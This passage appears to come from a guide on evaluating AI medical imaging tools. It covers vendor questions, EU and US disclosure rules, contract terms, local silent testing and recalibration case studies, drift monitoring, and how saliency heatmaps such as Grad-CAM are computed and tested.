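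| "We trained it on over a million images." | How many patients and hospitals is that, and which hospitals supplied only test images? |
| "There was no significant difference between groups." | How many patients in each group had the finding? |
| "There are no known safety issues." | Can you show us 20 misses and 20 false flags, picked at random? |
| "The heatmap shows why the AI made its decision." | How often does it cover the finding, and what does it show on a false flag? |
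| "A score of 80 means it's 80% sure." | Of the test patients who scored about 80, what share had the finding? |
| "The model is always improving." | Which version will we have, and who approves the next one? |

A salesperson who gives one of these answers may not know the details, so the hospital should give the developer time to reply. If no figures arrive, it should treat them as missing, as it would for a laboratory test with no published specificity. Omoumi and colleagues go further and advise marking a vendor down against its competitors if it can't explain in broad terms how its algorithm works.

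### Checking the answers against public documents

Several documents let a buyer check at least part of what the vendor says.

| Document | What to check | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| FDA summary | Intended use, the earlier device used for comparison, the main test results | May leave out training data, the threshold and subgroup results |
| Instructions for use | Excluded patients, warnings, software version | Often available only from the vendor |
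| CE certificate | Which product and manufacturer it covers | Contains no accuracy figures |
| Model card (a short description of a model's purpose, data, results and limits) | Known errors and unsuitable uses | The developer writes it and may choose what to include |
| Product register | Regulatory status, published papers | Entries may come from the vendor |

The FDA summary is the best place to start for a product on the US market. The vendor can supply the submission number, which begins with K for a device cleared through the 510(k) route, and the FDA's website has a page for each submission. The buyer should compare the intended-use wording with the brochure, then look for the number of test patients and the reported sensitivity. If the brochure gives a higher figure, the vendor should say which study it came from.

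The American and European versions of a product can differ. Omoumi and colleagues warn that a manufacturer may deliberately narrow a product's scope for its FDA application, so a European hospital may find that the FDA reviewed only some of the functions it is buying. For most AI imaging tools, a CE certificate shows that a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products under EU law, reviewed the manufacturer's technical file and internal processes. The hospital can ask to read parts of the file.

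Public information about AI imaging products often has large gaps. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored 14 CE-marked radiology products in a relatively high risk class on 55 questions, using public information from vendors' websites, scientific papers and the EU's device database. The median product earned 29% of the available points, and scores ranged from 6% to 61%. Training data and limits on use were among the areas with the lowest scores. The sample was small, and a manufacturer whose product scored low may still have the missing information, but a buyer would have to ask for it.

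### What the law obliges vendors to disclose

Medical-device law requires manufacturers to supply instructions on topics such as intended use and warnings, but neither EU nor US law yet requires vendors to answer every question listed above.

The EU's AI Act will require more. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess it, which is the case for most imaging tools. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires makers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them clear and comprehensive instructions covering accuracy, foreseeable risks, planned changes and help with interpreting the output. The Act requires results for particular groups of patients, and details of the training data, only where appropriate. A vendor could use that qualification to leave out the subgroup table a hospital most wants.

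The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed these duties for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A tool already on the market by then stays exempt unless the manufacturer significantly changes its design, so a private clinic that buys a tool in 2027 may never receive the new instructions. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A public hospital may need to ask its lawyers whether it counts as a public authority.

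The rules may still change. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit duties that duplicate equally protective requirements in device law. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed a separate reform of device law, which could remove medical devices from the high-risk requirements altogether, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026). The Omnibus kept devices under those requirements, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, but a buyer relying on the 2028 date should check what has happened to the December proposal.

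In the meantime, a vendor may say that it already complies with the AI Act's transparency rules. It may mean a different set of duties, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* confirm have applied since 2 August 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and labelling deepfakes. They don't require the vendor to give a hospital any accuracy figures.

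In the United States, the most relevant guidance is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It includes an example of a model card and advice on what manufacturers should tell users. But it was still a draft in July 2026, marked "not for implementation", and would not bind manufacturers even when final. The FDA had put the final version on the lower-priority part of its agenda.

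A 2024 federal rule, HTI-1, requires makers of certified health-record systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including the tools' training data and test performance. The requirement doesn't apply to a separate company whose AI tool a hospital connects to its PACS. The US health department has since proposed dropping the requirement, so hospitals should check whether it still applies before citing it to a vendor.

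### What vendors have reason to withhold

Vendors can reasonably keep some details of a model's design and training secret, because a competitor could use them. Brady and colleagues accept that openness has to be weighed against the loss of proprietary information, risks to privacy and malicious attacks. But a competitor can't copy a model from its sensitivity at one threshold or a list of the scanners in its test set. For more sensitive documents, such as the risk analysis, the hospital can sign a confidentiality agreement.

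Subgroup results are a harder request because they can be expensive. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points either way, a developer needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 138$$

patients with the finding in each group. If 1% of patients have the finding and the group makes up 5% of all patients, it would take about 276,000 consecutive examinations to reach that number. Developers can search archives for positive cases instead, but someone still has to confirm each diagnosis.

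Results are harder to produce for some groups than for others, though. Image headers usually record the patient's age and the scanner, so a developer can often break down results by either one using tests it has already run. Headers seldom record ethnicity, and European privacy law restricts its use. The Omnibus makes that restriction a weaker reason for having no ethnicity figures at all. Makers of high-risk systems already had a legal basis for using such data to look for bias, and the Omnibus extends it to the organisations that use those systems, with strict safeguards and only where strictly necessary.

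The trade association MedTech Europe notes in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* that manufacturers still face parallel requirements under the AI Act and device law. It says the delay to 2028 reflects one of its own recommendations.

Vendors may gain from disclosing more about their tools. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024) surveyed Swedish breast radiologists in late 2021. Of about 105 radiologists, 47 replied, and 25 of the 47 said they would trust an AI assessment to a high or somewhat high degree. Respondents also said that more information would help them decide how far to trust it. The survey recorded opinions, so it can't show whether radiologists with more information would catch more of a tool's errors.

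### Contract terms worth asking for

A hospital has most bargaining power before it signs. Many of the terms below turn questions from the two buying guides into commitments.

- **Trial:** The hospital may test the tool on its own patients before it commits to buying, and may publish the results or share them with other hospitals.
- **Written claims:** The vendor's answers on intended use, threshold and accuracy form part of the contract, with a right to cancel if they prove wrong.
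- **Updates:** The vendor gives notice of each new version and supplies a comparison with the old one. The hospital can postpone installation while it runs its own test, unless the update fixes an urgent safety fault.
- **Logs:** For every examination, the tool records the time, software version, score, threshold and output, including any failure to analyse the image. The hospital can export these records in a standard format.
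- **Errors:** A named person receives reports and replies within a fixed time. The vendor also tells the hospital about serious faults that other customers find.
- **Downtime:** The vendor guarantees a minimum level of availability and says who pays for repairs. Radiologists must still be able to open and report images when the tool fails.
- **Patient data:** The contract states where the vendor processes images, how long it keeps them, and whether it may use them to train other products.
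- **Price and exit:** The vendor sets out the cost of installation, extra scanners, training and future updates, along with the notice period for cancelling. The hospital keeps its logs after the contract ends.

The log clause is easy to overlook. If a radiologist reports a missed pneumothorax three months later, the hospital needs the original score and model version to find out whether the model gave a low score, the threshold was too high or the image never reached the tool. According to Taylor Wessing, once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, systems will have to record logs automatically, and the logs will have to be kept for at least six months. A hospital may want to keep them longer, because a missed cancer can take years to be discovered.

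Brady and colleagues say that licence fees are typically only a small part of the total cost, which also includes legal work, connection to existing systems, staff training and monitoring. A hospital that spends its whole budget on the licence may have no money left for the local testing that the contract allows.

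## Testing the tool on local patients and watching it in use

A trial clause in the contract lets the hospital test the tool but doesn't specify a method. Before anyone relies on the tool's flags, the hospital should test it on its own patients and scanners, at the threshold it will use. In their opinion article *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, Awais and Rehman (2026) compare the result to an antibiogram, a hospital's record of which antibiotics work against its local bacteria. Doctors don't assume that another hospital's antibiogram applies to their own patients, and Awais and Rehman argue that they should be equally careful with another hospital's accuracy figures.

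Before it sees any results, the department should write down how well the tool must perform, as the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends. Otherwise, people who have spent months installing the tool may accept whatever result it gets.

### Choosing the cases

A consecutive series gives a realistic flag rate and positive predictive value, and it includes the poor images that a hand-picked set tends to leave out. But it contains few patients with the finding.

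Alternatively, the department can search its archive for, say, 100 CT scans with a pulmonary embolism and add a random sample of 200 without one. Suppose the tool flags 85 of the 100 and 20 of the 200. Its sensitivity is 85% and its specificity 90%, but the share of flags that are correct in this set (81%) doesn't apply to routine use, where embolisms are less common. If 2% of the hospital's scanned patients have an embolism, 1,000 scans would produce 17 true flags and 98 false ones, so about 15% of flags would be correct.

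This kind of reweighting seems to work if the department collects the cases carefully. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* reports that enriched sets reweighted to the true share of cancers gave results statistically similar to those from full cohorts. The negative cases still have to be a random sample, not a set of unusually clean scans. The positive cases should include some that the first report missed, which the department can look for in later scans and discharge diagnoses.

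A department with enough time can use both methods, first estimating sensitivity from a mixed set of archived scans and then the flag rate from consecutive new patients.

### Deciding who has the finding

Few departments have the staff and money for experts to check every image. Researchers at Guy's and St Thomas', a large London hospital trust, ran a pulmonary embolism tool on 5,042 CT scans. According to *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, radiologists reviewed all 93 scans the tool had flagged and a random 107 it had not. Two consultants read each scan without knowing the tool's result, and a third settled any disagreements. The researchers limited the review to 200 scans because they were short of staff and had no funding.

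Reviewing every flag gives a good estimate of the positive predictive value. Sensitivity is much less certain, because the researchers had to assume that none of the 4,842 unreviewed scans contained an embolism. If an event doesn't occur in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. So even if all 107 of the reviewed unflagged scans had been clear, the rate of missed embolisms could be as high as 2.8%, or about 135 of the unreviewed scans. That many is unlikely, but a sample of 107 can't rule it out.

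An easy improvement is to search the radiologists' reports on all unflagged scans for the word "embolism" and send any matches to the reviewers. This finds cases that the tool missed and the radiologist caught, but not those that both missed.

### Running the tool silently

In a silent test, also called shadow mode, the tool processes new patients' images as they arrive, but the radiologists reporting them can't see its output. Because the output can't influence their reports, the two can be compared fairly, and a badly set threshold harms nobody. One NHS evaluation of a chest radiograph tool, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, used a silent period to choose the tool's settings and prepare the safety documents needed before clinical use.

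A silent test also reveals practical faults that an archive test can miss. The department should count the images that never reached the tool, those it could not analyse and those whose results came back too late to be useful. It should also compare the number of examinations in the PACS with the number in the tool's log, since nothing flags a missing image.

Brady and colleagues suggest using the comparison to calculate an "enhanced detection rate", which is the number of findings that the tool flagged but the report omitted, divided by the number of reports that mention the finding. If radiologists reported 40 embolisms and the tool found three more, the rate is 7.5%. Only real embolisms count, so someone has to check each extra flag. The rate is a best case because radiologists may reject some correct flags and accept some false ones.

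Somebody should look at disagreements between the tool and the report within a day or two. If the tool flags a pneumothorax that the report doesn't mention, the patient may already have gone home. Before the test starts, the department needs to name the person who will check such cases and contact the patient's doctor.

A 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, cited in the July 2026 scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found that health care has no formal guidance on running silent trials and that researchers describe and report them in widely differing ways.

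### How many cases are enough

Suppose the vendor claims a sensitivity of 95% and the tool finds 17 of 20 pneumothoraces in the local test. That is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 95%. If the vendor's claim were true, a result this low or lower would still occur by chance about once in 13 such tests. If the tool finds 85 of 100, the sensitivity is still 85%, but the interval narrows to about 77% to 91%. A result this low or lower would occur less than once in a thousand such tests if the claim were true, so the department has good reason to doubt the claim.

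The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many patients have the finding, so the total number of examinations can be misleading.

| Patients with the finding | 95% interval if the tool detects 85% | Consecutive examinations needed if 5% have it | If 1% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% to 95% | 400 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 77% to 91% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 79% to 89% | 4,000 | 20,000 |

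If 1% of patients had a pneumothorax, a department that takes 1,000 chest radiographs a month would need ten months to collect 100 cases. Collecting cancer cases through breast screening takes even longer. At a typical European rate of 0.5%, 10,000 examinations contain about 50 cancers, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 systematic review.

When a tool looks for many findings, a local test may include too few patients with the rarer ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, a CT study, calculated that it needed 59 patients with a finding to estimate sensitivity to within ten percentage points. It assumed that each of the 16 findings would be present in 25% of patients on average, which gave 236 examinations. But 236 examinations would include only about 12 positive cases of a finding that 5% of patients have.

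Planning the test around the number of positive cases is therefore safer. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* did this by setting a minimum of 65 confirmed cancers and estimating how long the study would have to run to reach it. The final count was 106.

Specificity is much easier to measure than sensitivity. In a month of 1,000 radiographs, about 990 patients have no pneumothorax, which is enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within two percentage points. Even a small department can therefore estimate within weeks how many false flags to expect, although it may never collect enough positive cases to measure sensitivity precisely.

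### A Scottish screening service that recalibrated its tool

Local conditions can change a tool's results, as they did at the screening service in Grampian, north-east Scotland. Researchers ran a commercial mammography tool on 55,916 past examinations from 2016 to 2019. At the vendor's preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. The tool still ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95, so the main problem was the threshold.

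The vendor used some of the local examinations to calculate a new threshold. When the researchers applied it and plotted the results by month, the share of women flagged jumped on each of four mammography machines, at different dates. The image headers showed that each jump followed an upgrade to the machine's software. Nobody had changed the AI tool, but it flagged 8% to 13% of women a month before the upgrade and 24% to 39% afterwards. The human readers' recall rate hardly changed.

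The vendor then set one threshold for each version of the machine software. The researchers tested both thresholds on 45,444 examinations that the vendor had not used to set them.

| | Vendor's preset threshold | Local thresholds | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Cancers detected, out of 303 | 298 | 277 | 261 |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |

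Adjusting the threshold avoided about 16,000 recalls but missed 21 more cancers. Even after the adjustment, the tool flagged more than twice as many women as the human reader. It also flagged more than the 9% of women that the UK programme accepts after two readers have settled their disagreements. Routine screening had found the 303 cancers. Of 138 cancers that came to light between screening rounds, the tool flagged 47 on the earlier mammogram, so some of its apparent false positives were early detections.

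### Two cases from 2026

Google's mammography tool had a similar problem in London. For *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran it silently at 12 sites in two screening services. They had set its thresholds using images several years old. After about two weeks, they compared the tool's recall rate with that of the first human reader, because it was too early to know which women had cancer. They wanted the gap to be no more than two percentage points.

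| | Tool, first two weeks or so | First reader, same period | Tool, after adjustment | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The adjustment brought the first service within the target but left the second well outside it. The tool's ranking had stayed accurate, with an AUROC of 0.98 for individual breasts in both the older and newer data. Because the test was silent, no woman was recalled unnecessarily while the team corrected the threshold.

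In Switzerland, a single threshold did not suit every kind of mammography machine. Blum, Morant and colleagues (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, 2026) tested a commercial tool on 22,673 mammograms from three kinds of machine. With the same threshold for all three, the tool flagged 23.5% of women on the Siemens machines but only 5.0% on the Philips machines. Giving each kind of machine its own threshold reduced the overall share flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and slightly raised the number of cancers caught.

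On the Philips machines, though, the tool still found only 27 of 35 cancers (77%), compared with 33 for the radiologists. The tool's figure is uncertain because there were so few cancers, and it is probably too high because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same women. The manufacturer had licensed the tool for all three machines. One of its executives said that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the weaker result.

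Even with separate thresholds, radiologists could misread the scores. The median score for cancers found by screening was 28 out of 100 on the Philips machines and 75 on the Siemens machines, so a radiologist who reads images from both could wrongly dismiss a score of 28 on a Philips image.

### Adjusting the threshold, restricting use or declining

These cases suggest that a new threshold may solve the problem if the tool ranks local patients well but flags too many or too few. The department should choose the threshold on one set of patients and check it on another. If the tool ranks patients poorly on one machine, a new threshold can only trade missed findings for false flags, so it is better to switch the tool off for that machine. The display should then read "not analysed" for its images.

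The department should decline the tool if it performs poorly on most local patients, or if the only threshold that catches enough disease produces more false flags than staff can check. It may also decline because the test was too small to show how well the tool works. It can then extend the silent run at little extra risk, since the output doesn't affect anyone's care.

Awais and Rehman expect every hospital to test a tool locally. They say that whether a hospital can also change the tool's threshold depends on what the product and the hospital's own rules allow, and that retraining the model will almost always require the vendor and a regulatory review.

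### Monitoring after the tool goes live

Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time, usually for the worse. It may happen gradually, as the patients change, or suddenly, as it did in Grampian. No single measure will detect every kind of drift.

| What to track | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate for each scanner | New scanner software, a new protocol or different patients | A loss of sensitivity for a rare finding |
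| Share of flags that radiologists accept | More false flags, or a change in how radiologists use the tool | Findings that the tool did not flag |
| Random sample of unflagged cases | More missed findings | Rare misses, unless the sample is large |
| Cases where tool and report disagree | A repeated fault, such as flagging skin folds | Cases where both are wrong |
| Images the tool did not analyse | A failed connection or a change in image format | Errors on the images it did analyse |

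The flag rate is the easiest measure to collect and needs no reference standard. The tool in the first worked example, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, raised 108 flags in 1,000 patients when 1% had the finding. If those patients were a month's chest radiographs and the finding was pneumothorax, the monthly count would usually vary by chance between about 89 and 127, so a month with 160 flags needs investigating.

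But the flag rate is a poor guide to missed disease. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, it would find five pneumothoraces a month instead of nine, and nobody would notice the total drop from 108 flags to 104.

Checking unflagged cases at random isn't efficient either. A monthly sample of 100 unflagged radiographs would turn up a missed pneumothorax about once every nine months while the tool is working normally, and about once every two months after the fall in sensitivity. Searching the reports of unflagged patients for "pneumothorax" finds more misses for less work, and later CT scans may reveal others. A small random sample is still worth keeping because it can find cases that both the tool and the radiologist missed.

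Awais and Rehman recommend concentrating expert review on disagreements, safety incidents and flags with serious consequences. This is a good way to find faults, but a department can't calculate sensitivity from cases it picked because something had gone wrong. When reviewing a disagreement, the expert should first read the image without knowing which answer came from the tool, then record who was right and why. Hall (2026) reports in *The Reading Room Podcast* that radiologists at Yale insert a standard phrase into the report when they reject a flag, so the department can search for disagreements later.

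An update to the AI tool or a scanner should trigger a separate check. Before the vendor updates the tool, the department can run the old and new versions on the same stored images and compare the scores as well as the flags. After a scanner upgrade, the department has to watch the flag rate on new patients separately for each scanner, because the stored images were taken before the change and can't test its effect. The person responsible for the AI tool therefore needs to know about every scanner upgrade in advance.

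Somebody also needs the authority to switch the tool off, and the American College of Radiology advises practices to decide in advance who that will be. A department could, for example, suspend the tool automatically if its flag rate doubled and nobody could explain why within two days.

### Why agreement with radiologists can mislead

Vendors' dashboards may show how often radiologists agree with the tool. In a silent test, this agreement is useful but imperfect evidence of the tool's accuracy, because the radiologists formed their opinions without seeing its output. Once they see the output before reporting, agreement partly measures the tool's influence on them.

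Suppose the tool flags 100 patients, 50 of them correctly. Radiologists who read the scans without seeing the flags, and made no errors, would agree with 50 of the flags. If they can see the flags and wrongly accept half of the false ones, they agree with 75, although the tool is no more accurate and 25 more patients have an incorrect report. A department that used those reports as its reference standard would count the 25 errors as correct flags.

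The same thing can happen with missed findings. A radiologist who looks less carefully at unflagged images may report one with a small pneumothorax as normal, and the dashboard will record agreement. The agreement figure can therefore improve as automation bias gets worse.

To avoid this, the department can ask radiologists to record an opinion before they see the output, at least for a sample of cases. It can also have a colleague reread some images without the output, or compare the output with the results of later CT, biopsy or surgery. Falling agreement should be interpreted with the same caution, since radiologists may be rejecting flags out of habit after too many false ones.

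### What small practices can manage

A practice with four radiologists and no data scientist may object that it can't do all this. Reviewing 300 test cases at three minutes each, with two readers, takes 30 hours, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements. Even Guy's and St Thomas' had to limit its review. Kelly and colleagues estimate that 150 to 200 cancers are needed to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points in any one group of women. They equate this with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but their own study found about eight screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, and at that rate it would take 19,000 to 25,000. The Royal College of Radiologists accepts in its 2026 guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, that monitoring requires proper infrastructure, expertise and funding.

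Awais and Rehman propose a minimum for departments without data scientists. The department assembles a representative local test set, compares the tool's output with radiologists' readings or a better reference standard, and checks the results for each main scanner. Afterwards, it tracks flags, overrides, disagreements and equipment changes. The American College of Radiology allows one person to fill several roles and vendors or regional groups to provide some of the support.

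Software can do part of the work. In *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026), Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, says that language models can extract findings from radiology reports and compare them with the tool's output. Radiologists then check a sample of the agreements and disagreements. Kottler's company makes AI reporting tools, but she acknowledges that the automated comparison alone can't give sensitivity or specificity. The comparison also relies on reports that the tool may have influenced.

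Small practices can also share the task. Several hospitals with the same scanners could combine their positive cases. Registries that pool results from many sites can help a practice see whether its flag rate is unusual. Shared results can't replace a check of the practice's own machines, as the Grampian upgrades showed.

A small practice can realistically measure its flag rate, check a few weeks of flags and count the images that the tool failed to analyse. It will have to rely on a sensitivity estimate from a larger hospital with similar patients and the same scanners, software version and threshold. If no such hospital has tested the tool, the practice doesn't know how much disease the tool will miss, and its radiologists should not treat an image as more likely to be normal because the tool didn't flag it.

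## How heatmaps are computed and how well they have tested

The local tests described above measure how often a tool's flags are correct. They do not assess the coloured overlay that many tools put on the image, though a radiologist may accept or dismiss a flag because of it. Researchers have tested these overlays many times, mostly on chest radiographs, with results poor enough that clinicians need to know which kind of overlay they are seeing and how the software made it.

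### Boxes, outlines and heatmaps

| Overlay | How the developer produces it | What it is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Trains a detection model on images in which people drew boxes | Where the finding is |
| Outline | Trains a segmentation model on images in which people marked every pixel of the finding | Where the finding is and how far it extends |
| Heatmap | Trains a model on labels such as "pneumothorax present", then computes the map from the model afterwards | Which parts of the image most influenced the score |

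A box or an outline predicts where the finding lies, so a department can compare it with a radiologist's mark and count the errors. A heatmap is meant to show which parts of the image the model relied on, so it can be accurate even if it misses the finding. For example, if a model relies on chest drains to detect a pneumothorax, an accurate heatmap highlights the drain.

Some AI tools make the boxes they display from heatmaps. The software keeps the hottest part of the map and draws a rectangle around it, so the size of the box depends on where the developer sets the cut-off. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, compared boxes made this way with 984 boxes drawn by radiologists. With the cut-off halfway up the map's range, the typical box from one common kind of heatmap covered 5.9 times the area of the radiologist's box. Raising the cut-off to three-quarters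 of the range, with the same heatmaps, reduced this to 1.45 times.

### From feature maps to a heatmap

Most of the studies below tested Grad-CAM, which grew out of an older method called class activation mapping. Both methods start from the last layer of a convolutional network, a model that passes small filters over the image in layer after layer. Each filter in the last layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern is present. Training determines these patterns, so nobody chooses them in advance.

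Many networks then average each feature map to a single number, multiply that number by a weight for the finding, and add up the results along with a constant called the bias. This total is the class score, which a further formula converts into a number between 0 and 1.

Class activation mapping uses the same weights but skips the averaging. It multiplies every cell of each feature map by that map's weight, then adds the maps together cell by cell:

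$$M_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the number in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, and $w_k$ is that map's weight for the finding.

Take a toy network with two feature maps, each a grid of two cells by two, and weights of 0.5 and 1:

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap has two hot cells, at the top left and bottom right, and its four cells average 1. The network gets the same number by averaging each feature map first, which gives 1 and 0.5, and then taking the weighted sum, 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1. This sum is the class score minus the bias.

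The two results always match, because the order of averaging and weighting doesn't matter. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) concludes from this that the heatmap in such a network is the class score spread out over the image, so it can't independently check whether the score is right.

Class activation mapping needs a network that ends with this averaging step. Grad-CAM works on others too, because it calculates its own weights from gradients. A gradient is the amount by which the class score would change, per unit, if one number in a feature map rose slightly. Grad-CAM takes these steps:

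1. Calculate the gradient of the class score for every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients within each feature map and use the result as that map's weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the maps together.
4. Set any negative cells to zero.
5. Stretch the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

In the toy network, raising any cell of the first feature map by 1 raises that map's average by a quarter and the score by 0.125. For the second map the figure is 0.25. With these weights, the sum is

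$$0.125\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+0.25\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the earlier map divided by four, so the two look identical once coloured.

Setting negative cells to zero hides any evidence against the finding. Suppose the toy network has a third feature map with a 3 at the bottom left and a weight of −1. That cell of the class activation map becomes −3, and the class score falls by 0.75, but Grad-CAM shows the cell as zero, so the radiologist sees the same two hot cells as before.

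### What the colours and the grid hide

Software usually scales each heatmap to its own range of values before colouring it, so the highest value is always red. A red area therefore has a high value only relative to the rest of the same image.

Give the original toy network, with its two feature maps, a bias of −2. The class score is then 1 − 2 = −1, which corresponds to an output of 0.27. Now take a second patient, in whom both feature maps have the same pattern with numbers four times as large. The class score is 4 − 2 = 2, and the output is 0.88. Once the software divides each map by its own maximum, both patients have exactly the same picture:

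$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A tool with a threshold of 0.50 would flag only the second patient. If it displayed a heatmap for both, a clinician could not tell the two patients apart by the colours.

The grid is also much coarser than the image. Chapagai and colleagues shrank each radiograph to 320 by 320 pixels, and the last layer of their convolutional network turned it into a grid of 10 by 10 cells. If the radiograph covers 40 cm of the patient, each cell covers a square 4 cm wide, and a nodule 1 cm across fills about a twentieth of a cell. The smallest hot spot on such a map is therefore far larger than the nodule. Stretching the grid over the radiograph smooths the squares into a rounded glow but adds no detail. Qiu's maps had only 7 by 7 cells.

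Resolution is a problem on CT and MRI too, where a heatmap also has to highlight the right slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps from a three-dimensional network. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core. The paper proposes a competing method and relied on one rater, but other raters would be unlikely to disagree much with a result of none out of 150.

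### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Other methods change the image and measure how the model's output responds, without examining the model's internal workings. Occlusion, the simplest, covers one patch of the image, runs the model again and records the change in the score. Suppose the man with chest pain from the first example has a pneumothorax score of 0.62. If covering the top of his left lung lowers it to 0.35 and covering his heart lowers it only to 0.61, the map will be hot over the top of the lung and cold over the heart.

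Covering one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears in two places. If either of two drains is enough to keep the score high, covering one changes the score very little.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the image into irregular regions of similar brightness, makes hundreds of copies with different combinations of regions hidden, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the model's output from which regions are visible. The weight of each region in that formula determines its colour on the heatmap.

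SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes the difference between the model's output for the patient's image and its average output for a set of background images, then divides that difference among the pixels. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings according to what each player adds, averaged over every order in which the players could have joined. Calculating the pixels' shares exactly would take far too long, so the software estimates them from samples.

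These methods run the model many times for each map. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies of the image for every LIME map and, because of the computation required, made LIME and SHAP maps for at most 500 radiographs per site.

Different methods can also produce different heatmaps for the same model and image. The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated its heat on the chest. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP ranked the flags in a similar order (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), but LIME agreed only weakly with either (0.06 to 0.45). A vendor's choice of method can therefore change what the radiologist sees, even if the model stays the same.

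### Whether the map depends on the trained model

If a heatmap explains what a model learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights in trained networks with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the image. After each step they recomputed the heatmaps and compared them with the originals. Most of the images were ordinary photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

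Grad-CAM passed the test, and so did plain gradient maps, which colour each pixel by how much changing it would change the score. Guided backpropagation, which also traces the score back to individual pixels but discards negative signals on the way, failed. Its maps hardly changed as the researchers wiped the upper layers. The same was true of guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. The researchers first reported that guided backpropagation maps did not change at all, but later corrected this because wiping the lowest layers does distort them.

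In a second test, the networks trained on shuffled labels, so they could only memorise the training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. Both Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

Adebayo and colleagues explain the failures by comparing the maps with the output of an edge detector, software that traces the outlines in any picture and needs no training. The two looked very similar. On a radiograph, a crisp map that follows the ribs and heart border may look more convincing than a blurred one, but an untrained network might produce much the same picture.

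Later researchers questioned how much the test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object and networks trained to recognise just one of them. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, because its maps picked out that object and differed visibly from those of a random network. Whether a method passes therefore depends partly on the images used. Binder and colleagues (2022) found the opposite weakness. Maps made of random noise easily score well, because noise changes completely every time and so looks sensitive to the model while carrying no information. Failing the test is a warning about a heatmap method, but passing it does not show that the maps are useful to a radiologist.

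### Whether the map lands on the finding

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020; published in a radiology journal in 2021) applied the randomisation test to heatmaps of chest radiographs. They also tested how well the heatmaps located abnormalities and how repeatable they were. They used eight heatmap methods on networks they had trained to detect pneumothorax or pneumonia, and compared the heatmaps with outlines of the pneumothoraces and boxes around the pneumonias.

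The researchers scored each map on how well the heat at each pixel predicted whether that pixel lay on the finding. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the hot pixels lie on the finding and cover most of it. A perfect score is 1. For comparison, they trained one network to outline pneumothoraces and another to draw boxes around pneumonia. They also made a single average map of where the finding usually appears and used it for every patient.

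| Overlay | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
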